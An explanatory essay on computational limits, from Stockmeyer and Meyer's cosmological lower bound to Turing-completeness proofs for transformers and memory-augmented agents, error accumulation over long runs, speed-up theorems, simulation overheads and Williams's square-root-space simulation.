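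Larry Stockmeyer did this for one problem in his 1974 doctoral thesis, in work with Albert Meyer. They published the result in a 2002 journal article, *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, where they explain that they wanted to prove at least one problem infeasible for reasonably small inputs.

Their problem is to decide whether sentences in a formal language called WS1S are true. The sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. WS1S can be used to state that one number comes directly after another, that a number belongs to a set, or that something holds for every number or set. For example, the sentence that every set with at least one member has a largest member is true because all the sets are finite. Mathematicians had known since about 1960 that a general method can decide every WS1S sentence.

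Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a Boolean circuit whose gates each take two bits and produce one needs more than 10^125 gates to decide all sentences of up to 610 characters. The blog post *P=NP* (2017) remarks that such sentences almost fit into two tweets. By Stockmeyer and Meyer's estimate, the known universe has room for at most 10^125 tightly packed protons. Today's larger estimate of the size of the observable universe would raise that figure only about tenfold. Even a circuit that uses random bits and is right with probability at least two-thirds still needs 10^125 gates for sentences of 614 characters.

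They counted gates because a useful bound on the difficulty has to include the size of the device, not only its running time. A finite-state machine could decide all these sentences in 610 steps if its states contained a table of the answers. But the table would be impossibly large, because there are about 10^1098 strings of 610 characters in their 63-symbol alphabet.

In outline, the proof uses a version of the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words" itself has fewer than twelve words. Most functions on a given number of bits need enormous circuits, and a fairly short WS1S sentence can describe the output of one such function for a given input. If a small circuit could decide every sentence of that length, it could be used to compute the function, which is impossible because the function needs an enormous circuit.

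The bound also applies to a computer with memory. We can turn a run of T steps into a circuit by copying the computer's logic once for each step and feeding each copy's output into the next. If one step takes G gates, the whole circuit has T × G gates. Suppose we allow a laptop 10^15 gates per step, which is more than a hundred for every bit in its memory and on its one-terabyte disk. If the laptop decides every sentence correctly, at least one sentence must take more than 10^110 steps. At a billion steps a second, that is about 3 × 10^93 years. A better program wouldn't help, because the program is part of the computer's starting memory and the bound already allows for it.

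The bound rules out a practical device that succeeds on every sentence of this length, but programs such as MONA still decide many WS1S sentences that arise when engineers check hardware and software. Stockmeyer and Meyer quote the computer scientist Eric Allender's remark that inside essentially every such growth result "there hides a concrete statement about physical reality". They knew of no other case where anyone had worked out that statement.

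### A test of fit

The unlimited-memory model fits a particular use of a computer if three conditions hold. The run must stay within the available memory. The program must not depend on how much memory there is, either in the size of its addresses and counters or in what it does when space is short. And the conclusion must not rest on inputs of unlimited length. The first condition is often easy to check in advance because, as β-redex observed, programs don't usually run out of memory at random.

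Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results, which requires room for about two copies of the list. Ten million names of 50 bytes each take up 500 megabytes, so two copies fit easily into 8 gigabytes of working memory. Two copies of a list of a hundred million names would need 10 gigabytes, which is too much for the working memory but not for the disk. If the program can use the disk, it will still sort the list correctly, but the time per step will change.

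It is harder to see whether the program depends on the size of memory. In 2006, the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported that many merge sorts and searches contained the same mistake. To find the middle of a list, they added two positions and halved the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could be too large for a 32-bit number and come out negative. The textbook proof of the method was sound, but it assumed numbers of unlimited size. If the programmer avoids this mistake, the proof that merge sort works applies to every list that fits in memory.

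We can also safely conclude that merge sort will be faster than a method whose running time is of order n². This is a claim about growth, but merge sort usually becomes faster at a few dozen names, so the claim applies to lists that fit in a real computer's memory.

A search can fail the test even when its input is tiny. In the fifteen puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty space. Breadth-first search finds a shortest solution by examining every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on, storing each position to avoid examining it twice. With a Turing machine's unlimited memory, this search solves every solvable puzzle. The puzzle has about 10.5 trillion reachable positions, and each takes 8 bytes to store. The laptop's 8 gigabytes hold a billion of them, less than one ten-thousandth of the total.

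The laptop therefore runs out of memory at around thirty moves, while the hardest positions take eighty. The number of new positions nearly doubles with each move at that stage, so the newer laptop with 32 gigabytes gets only about two moves further. A programmer could make the search discard old positions when memory is full, but it might then keep returning to positions it had discarded. The proof that the search finds a solution would no longer apply, and whether it found one could depend on the size of the laptop's memory.

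This failure comes from limited memory, not from the halting problem. With about 84 terabytes to store the positions, and addresses wide enough to reach them, the same program would finish and the unlimited-memory model would fit.

A different program can solve the memory problem on the old laptop. It follows one sequence of moves at a time, backs up when it reaches a set limit, and starts again with a higher limit if it finds no solution. It stores only the current sequence, which never needs to be longer than eighty moves. The run fits in memory, and the proof that the program finds a solution applies. But the hardest positions could take about 10^26 steps, or billions of years at a billion steps a second.

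## Language models with limited context and external storage

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The model can take in at most K tokens at once, a limit called its context window. When the text outgrows the window, the simplest program drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one.

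### The window as a state

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it calculates with, and they don't change during use. The computer also stores numbers to a fixed precision, so the same window always gives the same probabilities. If only the window carries over from one token to the next, its contents are the system's configuration. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that such a system is a finite-state machine under greedy decoding. Without new input, it must eventually stop or repeat itself.

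Suppose there are 100,000 possible tokens and the window holds 1,000. There are then (10^5)^1000, or 10^5000, possible full windows, yet recording which one is current takes only about 16,600 bits, or 2 kilobytes. A window of a million tokens takes only about 2 megabytes to record.

If the program draws tokens at random, the system is a finite Markov chain, which moves among finitely many states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked this out in detail in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, and illustrated it with a tiny model with two tokens, 0 and 1. Its window holds up to three tokens, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible windows. From 011 the model can move only to 110 or 111, because it drops the leading 0 and adds a digit. They trained the model on a sequence of 40 digits, then gave it every window to find all the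 probabilities of moving from one to another.

Zekri and colleagues proved that the probability of such a system's context window containing any particular text approaches the same long-run value whatever text it started with. The tiny model took about 300 steps to converge at an ordinary randomness setting and 30 at a higher one. At a low setting, it hadn't converged after a million steps.

For a full-sized model, the proof implies almost nothing about any run that people will see. Its guaranteed rate depends on the smallest probability of going from one full window to another in K steps. With 10^5000 full windows, that probability can't be more than 10^-5000, so the guarantee means little until the model has produced more than 10^5000 tokens. The prompt may stop affecting a real model's output much sooner, but the proof doesn't show when.

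The chain is also too large for these models to work only by looking up moves they saw in training. Zekri and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has about 10^9632 possible moves between windows. It trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so it can't have seen more than a negligible share of those moves and has to calculate the rest.

### Where the universality proofs find unlimited memory

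GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, neural networks whose attention layers let the calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens. Many papers claim that transformers are Turing-complete. A system with a fixed amount of memory, such as 2 kilobytes, is not Turing-complete, so every such proof has to assume unlimited memory in some form.

A language model could in principle keep unlimited memory in the precision of its numbers, because a number with unlimited digits can serve as a stack. Dividing the stack 0.01 by ten and adding 0.1 puts a 1 on top, which gives 0.101. Multiplying by ten and removing the whole-number part takes the 1 off again. Two stacks can replace a Turing machine's tape, so two of these numbers provide enough memory. But a real chip stores each number in a few dozen bits at most, so the digits at the bottom of the stack would soon be lost.

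In other proofs, the model records the run in a chain of thought, the intermediate tokens it writes before it answers. In a 2024 construction by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, each token records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move for one step of a Turing machine. To find what a square holds, the model looks back through these tokens. The window must therefore have room for the input and every step of the run, and the precision must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a low-precision version in which the number of layers must grow with that logarithm instead.

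Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that these results don't make any single model Turing-complete. If longer inputs need a longer window or more precise numbers, the proof describes a family of models, one for each input length. They compare this to Boolean circuits, where a separate circuit handles each input length and nobody calls any one circuit universal. C has the same problem, because each implementation fixes the size of its pointers. The objection is correct, but the proofs are still useful as statements about how long a window or how much precision a computation needs.

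### Window length and tape length

The most exact statement of this kind comes from Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. They keep both the number of weights and the precision fixed, and let only the window grow. Let s(n) be a window length that never falls as the input length n rises and is always at least n. They proved that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that such transformers can solve with a window of at most a fixed multiple of s(n) tokens, and the right side is the set that Turing machines can solve with at most a fixed multiple of s(n) squares of tape. A transformer of this kind whose window grows in proportion to the input therefore has the power of a linear bounded automaton. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved with a window of n² tokens but not with any fixed multiple of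 n tokens.

In the easy half of the proof, a Turing machine simulates the transformer using only a fixed multiple of s(n) tape squares. It keeps the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and computes the next one from them.

The other half uses a Post machine, a finite control with a queue instead of a tape. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and may add one at the back. The queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a loop. Suppose it holds a, b, b, and the Turing machine would write X over the a and move right. The Post machine removes the a and adds an X, which leaves b, b, X, with the next square at the front. A move to the left takes longer, because the machine has to pass most of the loop from front to back before the square it needs reaches the front.

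A context window that drops its oldest token and gains a new one already behaves like a queue. In the construction, each token stands for a tape symbol together with a control state. To produce the next token:

1. The attention layer fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest.
2. The rest of the network looks up the rule for that pair and outputs a new symbol and state as one token.
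3. The oldest token drops out of the window.

One layer with a single attention head is enough.

The saving in window length can be large. The one-tape machine that matches a thousand a's against a thousand b's takes 2,002,001 steps but uses only 2,001 squares. Ignoring constant factors, a construction that stores every step needs a window of about two million tokens, while Li and Wang's needs about two thousand. But Li and Wang's construction may cycle through the whole queue for each step, which could take four billion tokens in total.

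*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) removes most of this overhead by using many queues of different sizes. Simulating one step of a k-tape machine then takes on the order of s(n)^(6k/K) tokens, where K is the number of layers times the number of attention heads per layer. With two tapes and K = 6,000, the exponent is 0.002, so the number of tokens per step hardly rises as the window grows. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) compares several constructions by precision, depth, window and tokens per step, though its figures exclude setting up the run.

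Lengthening the window of the fixed-size model in the 2025 proof requires changing the formula that marks positions, because the model finds the oldest token by its distance from the newest, and that distance is the window length. All the other weights stay the same.

This detail explains an apparent contradiction with *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however many intermediate tokens it writes. The paper also keeps the position formula fixed. At fixed precision, the formula's values start to repeat on long inputs, and some attention weights become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

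### Storage outside the window

An external store allows everything inside the model to stay fixed, including the window. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to a memory that stores values under names. He used it to imitate a universal Turing machine with fifteen states and two symbols. The memory held the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. In each cycle, a short program did the following:

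1. It fetched the prompt for the current state and inserted the symbol under the head.
2. It sent this text to the model, whose reply named a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state.
3. It carried out these instructions in the memory.

The prompt never includes the rest of the tape, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. There are 30 pairs of state and symbol, but one state acts the same way on both symbols. Schuurmans tried all 29 prompts with greedy decoding, and each reply was correct. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, this proves that every run will be correct, however long.

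A critic could credit the interesting part of the result to the memory and the program, since a table with 29 entries could replace the model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accepted that the outside program weakened the earlier result and tried to do without the program. They gave Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 a fixed set of instructions and a two-symbol window that moves along a string one symbol at a time. The model's output is added to the end of the string, where the window later reaches it. They checked 2,027 rules one by one, and the model followed them all.

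Only 16 of those rules output two symbols instead of one, but the result depends on them because each step uses up one symbol. Without these rules, the string could never get longer, and the system would be a linear bounded automaton. Even in this construction, something outside the model has to store the string. The construction is also very slow, taking about a billion calls to the model to simulate one move of the head to the right when the string has a thousand symbols.

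Cui and colleagues conclude that a system's power depends mainly on how the surrounding program handles text that doesn't fit in the window. Their results and Schuurmans's give the following picture for a model with fixed weights, precision and window:

| What the program does with text that doesn't fit | Most the system can do |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | What a finite-state machine can do |
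| Adds one token to the end of the waiting text for each one it drops | What a linear bounded automaton can do |
| Does the same, but can add two tokens at a time | What a Turing machine can do |
| Reads and writes an external memory | What a Turing machine can do |

Several coding agents (programs that let a language model edit files and run commands) summarise older text when the context window fills up. An agent that had only its summaries couldn't recognise palindromes of every length, but one that can also write files could if its storage were unlimited.

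An agent with files works much like the person with pencil and paper that Turing described in 1936. The model and its window are the finite control, the files are the tape, and the file name and line number give the position of the head. Suppose an agent has to rename a function in two thousand files, which contain far more text than its window holds. It can list the files, then open each one in turn, make the change and tick it off. The ticks serve the same purpose as the X's that the matching machine writes over the a's, and they let the agent continue even after its window no longer holds any of the earlier files.

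Proofs about agents of this kind depend on assumptions about the storage. *Neural Paging* (2026) stores the tape as blocks labelled with addresses, and requires a memory that grows with the input and a search that meets stated conditions. Qiao and colleagues divide the agent into a transformer that determines whether to stop, another that computes the next step, and a memory. They show that this agent can simulate any Turing machine if its memory grows in proportion to the input and the number of steps. A physical disk is finite, so an agent that uses one is again a finite-state machine, but its owner can add disks without retraining the model.

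### Errors over long runs

Most of these proofs use hand-chosen weights. They show that a transformer with suitable weights exists, but *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) acknowledges that this doesn't mean training will find them. Schuurmans used trained models, but he described the first one's behaviour as brittle. Some other models failed altogether, and he couldn't get reliable answers to if-then-else instructions.

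The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models have difficulty keeping track of state, and takes the proofs as a sign that there is no fundamental reason for this difficulty. That is a fair conclusion about transformers as a class, but a particular model's trained weights may not implement the required rules reliably.

Even a small error rate per step can make a long run unlikely to finish without an error. If each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of N steps without an error is (1 − p)^N. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 steps, this is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

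| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real errors aren't always independent. If they cluster, more runs will be error-free than the table suggests. With greedy decoding, a model that gets one rule wrong will get it wrong every time that exact prompt comes up.

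Correcting errors greatly improves the odds. If a test catches 99 of every 100 errors and the agent then redoes the step correctly, the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the chance of 10,000 good steps rises to about 90%. Taking the majority answer of three attempts at each step instead would raise the chance to 97%, but only if the attempts fail independently, and attempts by the same model may well share a mistake.

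Qiao and colleagues tested the effect of working in small steps on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. A model either answered in a single response, with optional written reasoning, or worked as an agent that chose one operation at a time, calculated it and wrote the result back to memory. Working as an agent raised GLM4.5-air's accuracy from 72.92% to 83.38%. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent was ahead by 35 percentage points. On short expressions, the agents sometimes only matched the single models or did worse, because each extra step was another chance for error. The agent's memory did not check its answers, so the gain came from making each step easier.

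An agent can often write a program for the processor to run instead of carrying out many steps itself. A processor can run the matching machine's two million steps without a mistake, while a model that averaged one error per million steps would finish them without an error only about 14% of the time. But Cui and colleagues point out that if the agent can run any program, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of the model.

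### What a forecaster can infer

If someone proves that an agent with expandable storage is Turing-complete, a forecaster can infer that the length of its context window doesn't permanently rule out any computable task. A task that needs more memory may need only more disk space, not a new model. But the forecaster should check whether the proof applies to the agent as people run it or to a family of models with ever longer context windows.

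The forecaster can't infer from Turing-completeness that the agent will find a method for the task, carry it out reliably or finish in a reasonable time. Turing-completeness also doesn't help to compare one generation with the next, because even a 29-entry table with a tape is Turing-complete. Suppose two successive agents are both Turing-complete, and the newer one makes an error in 0.01% of its steps instead of 0.1%. On tasks of 100 steps, its success rate rises from 90% to 99%. On tasks of 10,000 steps, it rises about eight-thousandfold, from 0.005% to 37%.

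## What computing theory says about constant differences in speed

A proof that two agents are Turing-complete doesn't show how long either takes to compute something. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory computations need, but it usually ignores constant factors. If one laptop sorts every list five times as fast as another, a complexity theorist normally treats the two as equivalent. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how much work the theorist lets a machine do in one step.

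### Why theorists ignore constant factors

Counting an algorithm's steps requires deciding what counts as one step. A different choice usually multiplies the total by a constant and leaves its order of growth unchanged. Merge sort takes on the order of n log n comparisons to sort n names on both a 1950 computer and a new laptop, whereas a running time given in seconds would have gone out of date within a few years.

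*Which arithmetic operations can be performed* (2022) describes the Turing machine as too rudimentary for most concrete algorithms. Designers analyse those algorithms on the more realistic random-access machine, but they still count steps only up to a constant factor.

### The linear speed-up theorem

A stronger reason to ignore constant factors for Turing machines is that a designer can make them as small as they like. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved this in 1965 in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*. Their proof relies on the designer being able to choose any finite number of tape symbols.

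Suppose a machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps on inputs of length n. For any positive number c, however large, another machine with the same number of tapes solves it in at most

f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps.

The new machine packs m neighbouring symbols into one. If m is 3, for example, then "abb" becomes a single symbol, and a string of six letters takes up two squares. The machine works as follows:

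1. It reads the input, writes a packed copy on another tape, and returns to the start of the copy. This accounts for the 2n + 3 steps.
2. Each head moves right, left, left and right again, which takes four steps. The control now remembers the packed symbol under each head and the packed symbols on either side.
3. An old head could move at most m squares in m steps, so the control already holds everything it could reach. The control's table gives the combined result of all m steps at once.
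4. The machine writes the changes back in at most two more steps. Two are enough because an old head can't write on both sides of its starting block within m steps.

The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run ends. Six new steps replace m old ones, so a speedup by a factor of c requires m = 6c.

The one-tape machine that matches a thousand a's against a thousand b's takes 2,002,001 steps. If we give it a second tape and pack 600 symbols into one, it takes about 20,020 steps to do the matching and 4,003 to pack the input, so it is 83 times as fast. With ten thousand of each letter, it is 98 times as fast. The two-tape matching machine gains nothing, because it already spends most of its time reading its input. *Theory Wrap_Convention*, part of a computer-checked proof of the theorem, uses a textbook convention that sets the minimum at n + 1 steps, the time it takes to read n letters.

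The new machine needs a separate symbol for every possible block of m old ones. For a machine with two symbols, that is 2^m:

| Gain in steps | Old symbols in each new one | New symbols needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 60 | about 10^18 |
| 100 | 600 | about 10^180 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | about 10^1806 |

The control's table needs entries for all these symbols, and for a hundredfold gain that means far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. With 600 letters to a square, the input of two thousand letters fits into four squares, so the machine comes close to looking up the answer in a table.

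The theorem is about the number of steps, not how long each step takes. Nobody could build a control that found the right entry among 10^180 in the time the old machine took for one step. The control could instead work out each entry as needed by going through the 600 old steps, but then it would save no time. Engineers use the same idea on a small scale. A 64-bit processor has wider circuits than an 8-bit processor, so it can add two 64-bit numbers in one operation, while the 8-bit processor has to add them in eight pieces.

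Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, use the theorem to justify how theorists classify problems. If a multi-tape machine can solve a problem in 100n² steps, another can solve it in n² steps once the input is long enough. Nobody can therefore prove that, on Turing machines in general, a problem needs 5n² steps but doesn't need 6n².

### Jones's theorem on constant factors

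Neil Jones proved in 1993 that constant factors in running time matter when the programming language is fixed. His programs store their data as a binary tree, in which each node has at most two children, and they always start from the root. As Blass and Gurevich state the result in *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs*, there is a constant c such that, for every positive d, some problem can be solved in c·d·n steps but not in d·n steps, where n is the size of the input.

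Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) filled in the programming details and found that c = 232 is enough. Suppose two computers run this language and one is 232 times as fast. For any deadline that grows in proportion to the length of the input, there is a problem that the faster computer can always solve in time and the slower one can't, whatever program it runs.

The proof reverses answers as the proof of the space hierarchy theorem does, but it limits steps instead of tape. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs in the same language, does the imitating. No program that finishes within the limit can solve the interpreter's problem, and the interpreter exceeds the limit by only a fixed factor. Blass and Gurevich call the imitated program the prey, the interpreter the predator, and the largest slowdown per step the lag factor. The proof works only if one lag factor holds for every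 prey.

Turing machines have no such factor if their alphabets can be of any size. A universal machine has a fixed alphabet. If that alphabet has two symbols, the machine needs 600 squares to record one symbol from an alphabet of 2^600 symbols. It may have to read all 600 squares to imitate one step, which cancels the gain from packing. The two theorems differ because Jones fixes in advance how much one step can do, while Hartmanis and Stearns let the designer choose this separately for each machine.

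A laptop is closer to Jones's model in this respect, because its processor has a fixed set of instructions and a programmer can't add one that does the work of six hundred. Ben-Amram and Jones (2000), in *Computational complexity via programming languages*, likewise argue that a programming language is a more practical model than a Turing machine. In 2003, Ben-Amram showed that even a 1% increase in time lets such programs solve new problems, if the time limit grows faster than n but no faster than some fixed power of n.

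Linear speed-up also depends on how memory is arranged. Kenneth Regan's *Linear Speed-Up, Information Vicinity, and Finite-State Machines* compared models by how much memory a machine can reach in t steps. A machine with k tapes can reach k(2t + 1) squares, but in a tree the number grows exponentially. Regan argued that linear speed-up is possible only where reach grows like a fixed power of t. A packed block on a tape has two neighbours to collect, but one in a tree can have 2^m, and collecting them all takes far longer than the m steps it is meant to replace. Physical memory occupies three-dimensional space and signals travel at a limited speed, so its reach can grow at most like t³. A laptop's reach is therefore more like a tape machine's, although its instructions are fixed, as they are in Jones's machine.

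Blass and Gurevich extended Jones's theorem to random-access machines with ordinary arithmetic. They also pointed out that what a machine can do in linear time depends on whether it can add, or add and multiply, in one step. The problems in these proofs were constructed only so that every faster program fails to solve them, so the theorem doesn't show that a computer 232 times as fast will do more of what its owner wants. Blass and Gurevich described proving such results for natural problems as a long-term goal.

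### How much it costs one machine to imitate another

A universal machine has a fixed number of tapes, but the machine it imitates may have more. If it stores them all on one tape, its head has to travel between the positions of the imitated heads, and T imitated steps can take on the order of T² real ones. Zwirn and Delahaye cite the result that a one-tape machine never needs more than the square of the time a machine with several tapes takes. Some tasks, such as recognising palindromes, do need that much time.

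Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns found a faster method in 1966. Their two-tape machine imitates T steps of any multi-tape machine in at most C × T × log T steps, where C depends on the imitated machine's alphabet, states and tapes, but not on the input.

Their machine keeps all the imitated heads in one place and shifts the contents of each tape past them. To avoid moving a whole tape at every step, it leaves empty squares in zones that double in size with distance from the heads. Most shifts then rearrange only the nearest zones. A zone of 2^i squares needs rearranging at most once in about 2^i steps, and each rearrangement takes about 2^i steps. Rearranging the zones of any one size therefore takes about T steps over the whole run, and there are about log T sizes. For a run of a billion steps, log T is about 30.

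In *The problem of space invariance for sequential machines*, Slot and van Emde Boas (1988) studied the memory part of a broader claim about different kinds of machine, which they called the invariance thesis. Under this thesis, reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead in time and a constant-factor overhead in space. Polynomial overhead means that T steps become at most a constant times some fixed power of T, such as T² or T³. According to van Emde Boas (2012), in *Turing Machines for Dummies*, the thesis is true of Turing machines with extra tapes, extra heads or tapes of more than one dimension.

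The thesis covers only "reasonable" machines. A machine that multiplies numbers of any length in one step could start with 2, square it forty times, and produce a number with more than a trillion binary digits. No Turing machine could write that number down in a comparable time. Van Emde Boas also discusses models with unlimited parallel processing, which can solve in polynomial time whatever an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. Theorists usually leave such machines out, so the thesis is partly a definition of which machines to compare.

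Polynomial overhead is a much weaker promise than a constant speed factor. The table compares a machine that needs five times as many steps as another with one that needs the square:

| Steps on the first machine | Five times as many | The square |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 5 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 billion | 5 billion | 10^18 |

At a billion steps a second, the times in the last row are one second, five seconds and 32 years. The gap widens when simulations run inside one another. With three levels of simulation, a fivefold slowdown at each level multiplies the time by 125, while squaring the time at each level turns T into T^8.

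Theorists know more exact limits for some pairs of models. *Machine Models and Linear Time Complexity*, also by Regan, considers a random-access machine that takes longer to handle longer numbers and addresses. A Turing machine with d-dimensional tapes can simulate t units of that machine's time in order t^(1+1/d)/log t steps. That is nearly t² with ordinary tapes, but less than t^(4/3) with three-dimensional ones. Regan reported that nobody had proved any such gap necessary for yes-or-no problems solvable in linear time. A better simulation might exist, so the known overhead is only an upper limit on the difference in speed between the machines.

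### Quantum computers

van Emde Boas (1990), in *Machine Models and Simulation*, discussed the invariance thesis at length four years before Peter Shor presented the best-known evidence against its claim about time. Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a whole number in polynomial time. His method takes roughly the cube of the number of digits. For the best published methods on ordinary computers, the time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits.

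If ordinary computers can't factor numbers in polynomial time, and quantum computers are reasonable machines, then the thesis is wrong about time. Nobody has proved the first condition, and someone may yet find a fast factoring method for ordinary computers. The second depends on whether engineers can control errors in large quantum computers.

Quantum computers can compute only the functions that Turing machines can. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by adding up the contributions of every path the quantum calculation could take. This needs only polynomial memory, because the ordinary computer can handle one path at a time, but the number of paths grows exponentially.

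Other quantum gains are much smaller. An ordinary computer has to check about N items in the worst case to find one marked item in an unordered list of N. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum method takes about √N steps, which is a thousand times fewer for a million items and a million times fewer for a trillion. Suppose each quantum step takes a million times as long as an ordinary one. The quantum computer is then slower for a list of a billion items, equally fast for a trillion, and a thousand times as fast for 10^18. A speed ratio measured on a list of one size therefore doesn't apply to lists of other sizes.

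### What a thousandfold speed factor buys

Even when a single speed factor does describe two machines exactly, its value depends on the algorithm. Suppose one computer can take a billion steps before a deadline and another can take a trillion. The largest inputs they can handle are roughly these:

| Steps needed for size n | Slower computer | Faster computer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 times |
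| n log n | 40 million | 29 billion | 730 times |
| n² | 32,000 | 1 million | 32 times |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 2^n | 29 | 39 | 10 more units |

For an algorithm that takes 2^n steps, each thousandfold speedup adds only about ten to the input size n it can handle in the same time. A better algorithm can help far more. Replacing a 2^n method with an n³ method cuts the work by a factor of 131 at n = 20 and by a factor of 17 million at n = 40, from about a trillion steps to 64,000.

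However, a method whose step count grows more slowly isn't always faster. A method that takes 10^40 × n steps takes fewer steps than one that takes n² only when n exceeds 10^40, and running both on a faster computer doesn't change that threshold.

Real algorithms of this kind exist. The method children learn at school for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced one that takes on the order of n log n. Their proof uses the new method only for numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits and an older one for shorter numbers. The exponent 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38, whereas the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, far too few to store such a number at one bit per atom. Harvey and van der Hoeven didn't try to make the threshold small, so a refined version might be useful for much shorter numbers,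 but a programmer can't work out how short from the growth rate alone.

### Whether a problem has a fastest program

For some problems, the time hierarchy theorem limits how much faster a better algorithm could be. Hartmanis and Stearns proved the first version in 1965, and Hennie and Stearns improved it with a faster simulation. Roughly, if a time limit g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), multi-tape Turing machines can solve some problem within g(n) steps but not within any fixed multiple of f(n). A machine must be able to calculate both time limits quickly enough to enforce them.

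For example, some problem is solvable in order n² × (log n)² steps but not in order n². The proof resembles Jones's, but here imitating a machine multiplies the number of steps by a logarithmic factor. Jones's theorem has no logarithm because imitation in his setting doesn't add that factor.

The theorem also guarantees that there are problems that take at least n^4999 steps and aren't much harder than that. No quick program can solve these correctly for every input. But the theorem doesn't identify which everyday problems are like this, or show whether a particular program can be improved.

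Zwirn and Delahaye apply the theorem to universal machines. A faster universal machine would speed up every program it ran, including programs for problems whose solutions can be sped up only slightly. They conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of order (log n)². This limit concerns the number of steps, so it doesn't apply to faster hardware.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. His speed-up theorem covers any computable amount of improvement, such as from 2^t steps to t. For each such amount, there is a solvable problem for which every program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the replacement, so the improvements never end.

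With this choice of improvement, the problem must be extremely hard, because each program in the series takes at least 2^t steps where the next takes t. On long enough inputs, every program in the series takes more than 2^n steps, more than 2^(2^n), and more than any taller tower of exponents. The faster program may also be slower on finitely many inputs, which could include every input anyone will ever use. Blum showed in 1971 that no general procedure can take a program for a given function and always return one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. A machine that rewrites its own programs can't get around this limit, though it could still find many improvements.

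Questions about the fastest program also change when there are only finitely many inputs. Zwirn and Delahaye remark that the fastest program for producing one particular result is always one that simply prints it. That program's running time doesn't include the work needed to find the result in the first place.

### Saving memory at the cost of time

A run of t steps visits at most t squares of each tape, and it may need far fewer. In 1975, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed that a Turing machine can reproduce any multi-tape run of t steps using on the order of t/log t squares. Nobody improved much on this for fifty years, until Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that on the order of √(t log t) squares are enough.

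If we ignore constant factors, a run of a trillion steps needs about 25 billion squares by the older method and 6.3 million by the new one. Williams found this very surprising because researchers had apparently believed for decades that no method could simulate t steps in even t^0.999 squares.

The method avoids storing most of the run and recalculates parts of it when it needs them. In outline:

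1. It divides the run into periods of b steps and each tape into blocks of b squares.
2. To find out what a period produces, it needs the result of the period before and the contents of the tape blocks in use, as they stood when the heads last left them. Each period therefore depends directly on only a few earlier ones.
3. Starting from the last period, it traces these dependencies back to the input. They form a tree about t/b levels high, in which the same period can appear many times.
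4. It evaluates the tree with a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024.

The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps about b symbols for each level, which comes to t symbols in total and saves nothing. Cook and Mertz's method lets the levels share memory. It adds new values to squares that already hold something else and later subtracts them to restore the old contents. It needs a few blocks of b symbols, plus about log b for each level. The total is on the order of

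b + (t/b) × log b,

which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

The method saves memory but takes far more time. Which earlier periods matter depends on how the heads moved between blocks, and this isn't known in advance. The method guesses whether each head moved left, moved right or stayed after each period, evaluates the whole tree, and tries another guess if the evaluation shows that the first was wrong. A trillion steps make about 158,000 periods, so there are more than 10^75,000 possible guesses for a single tape.

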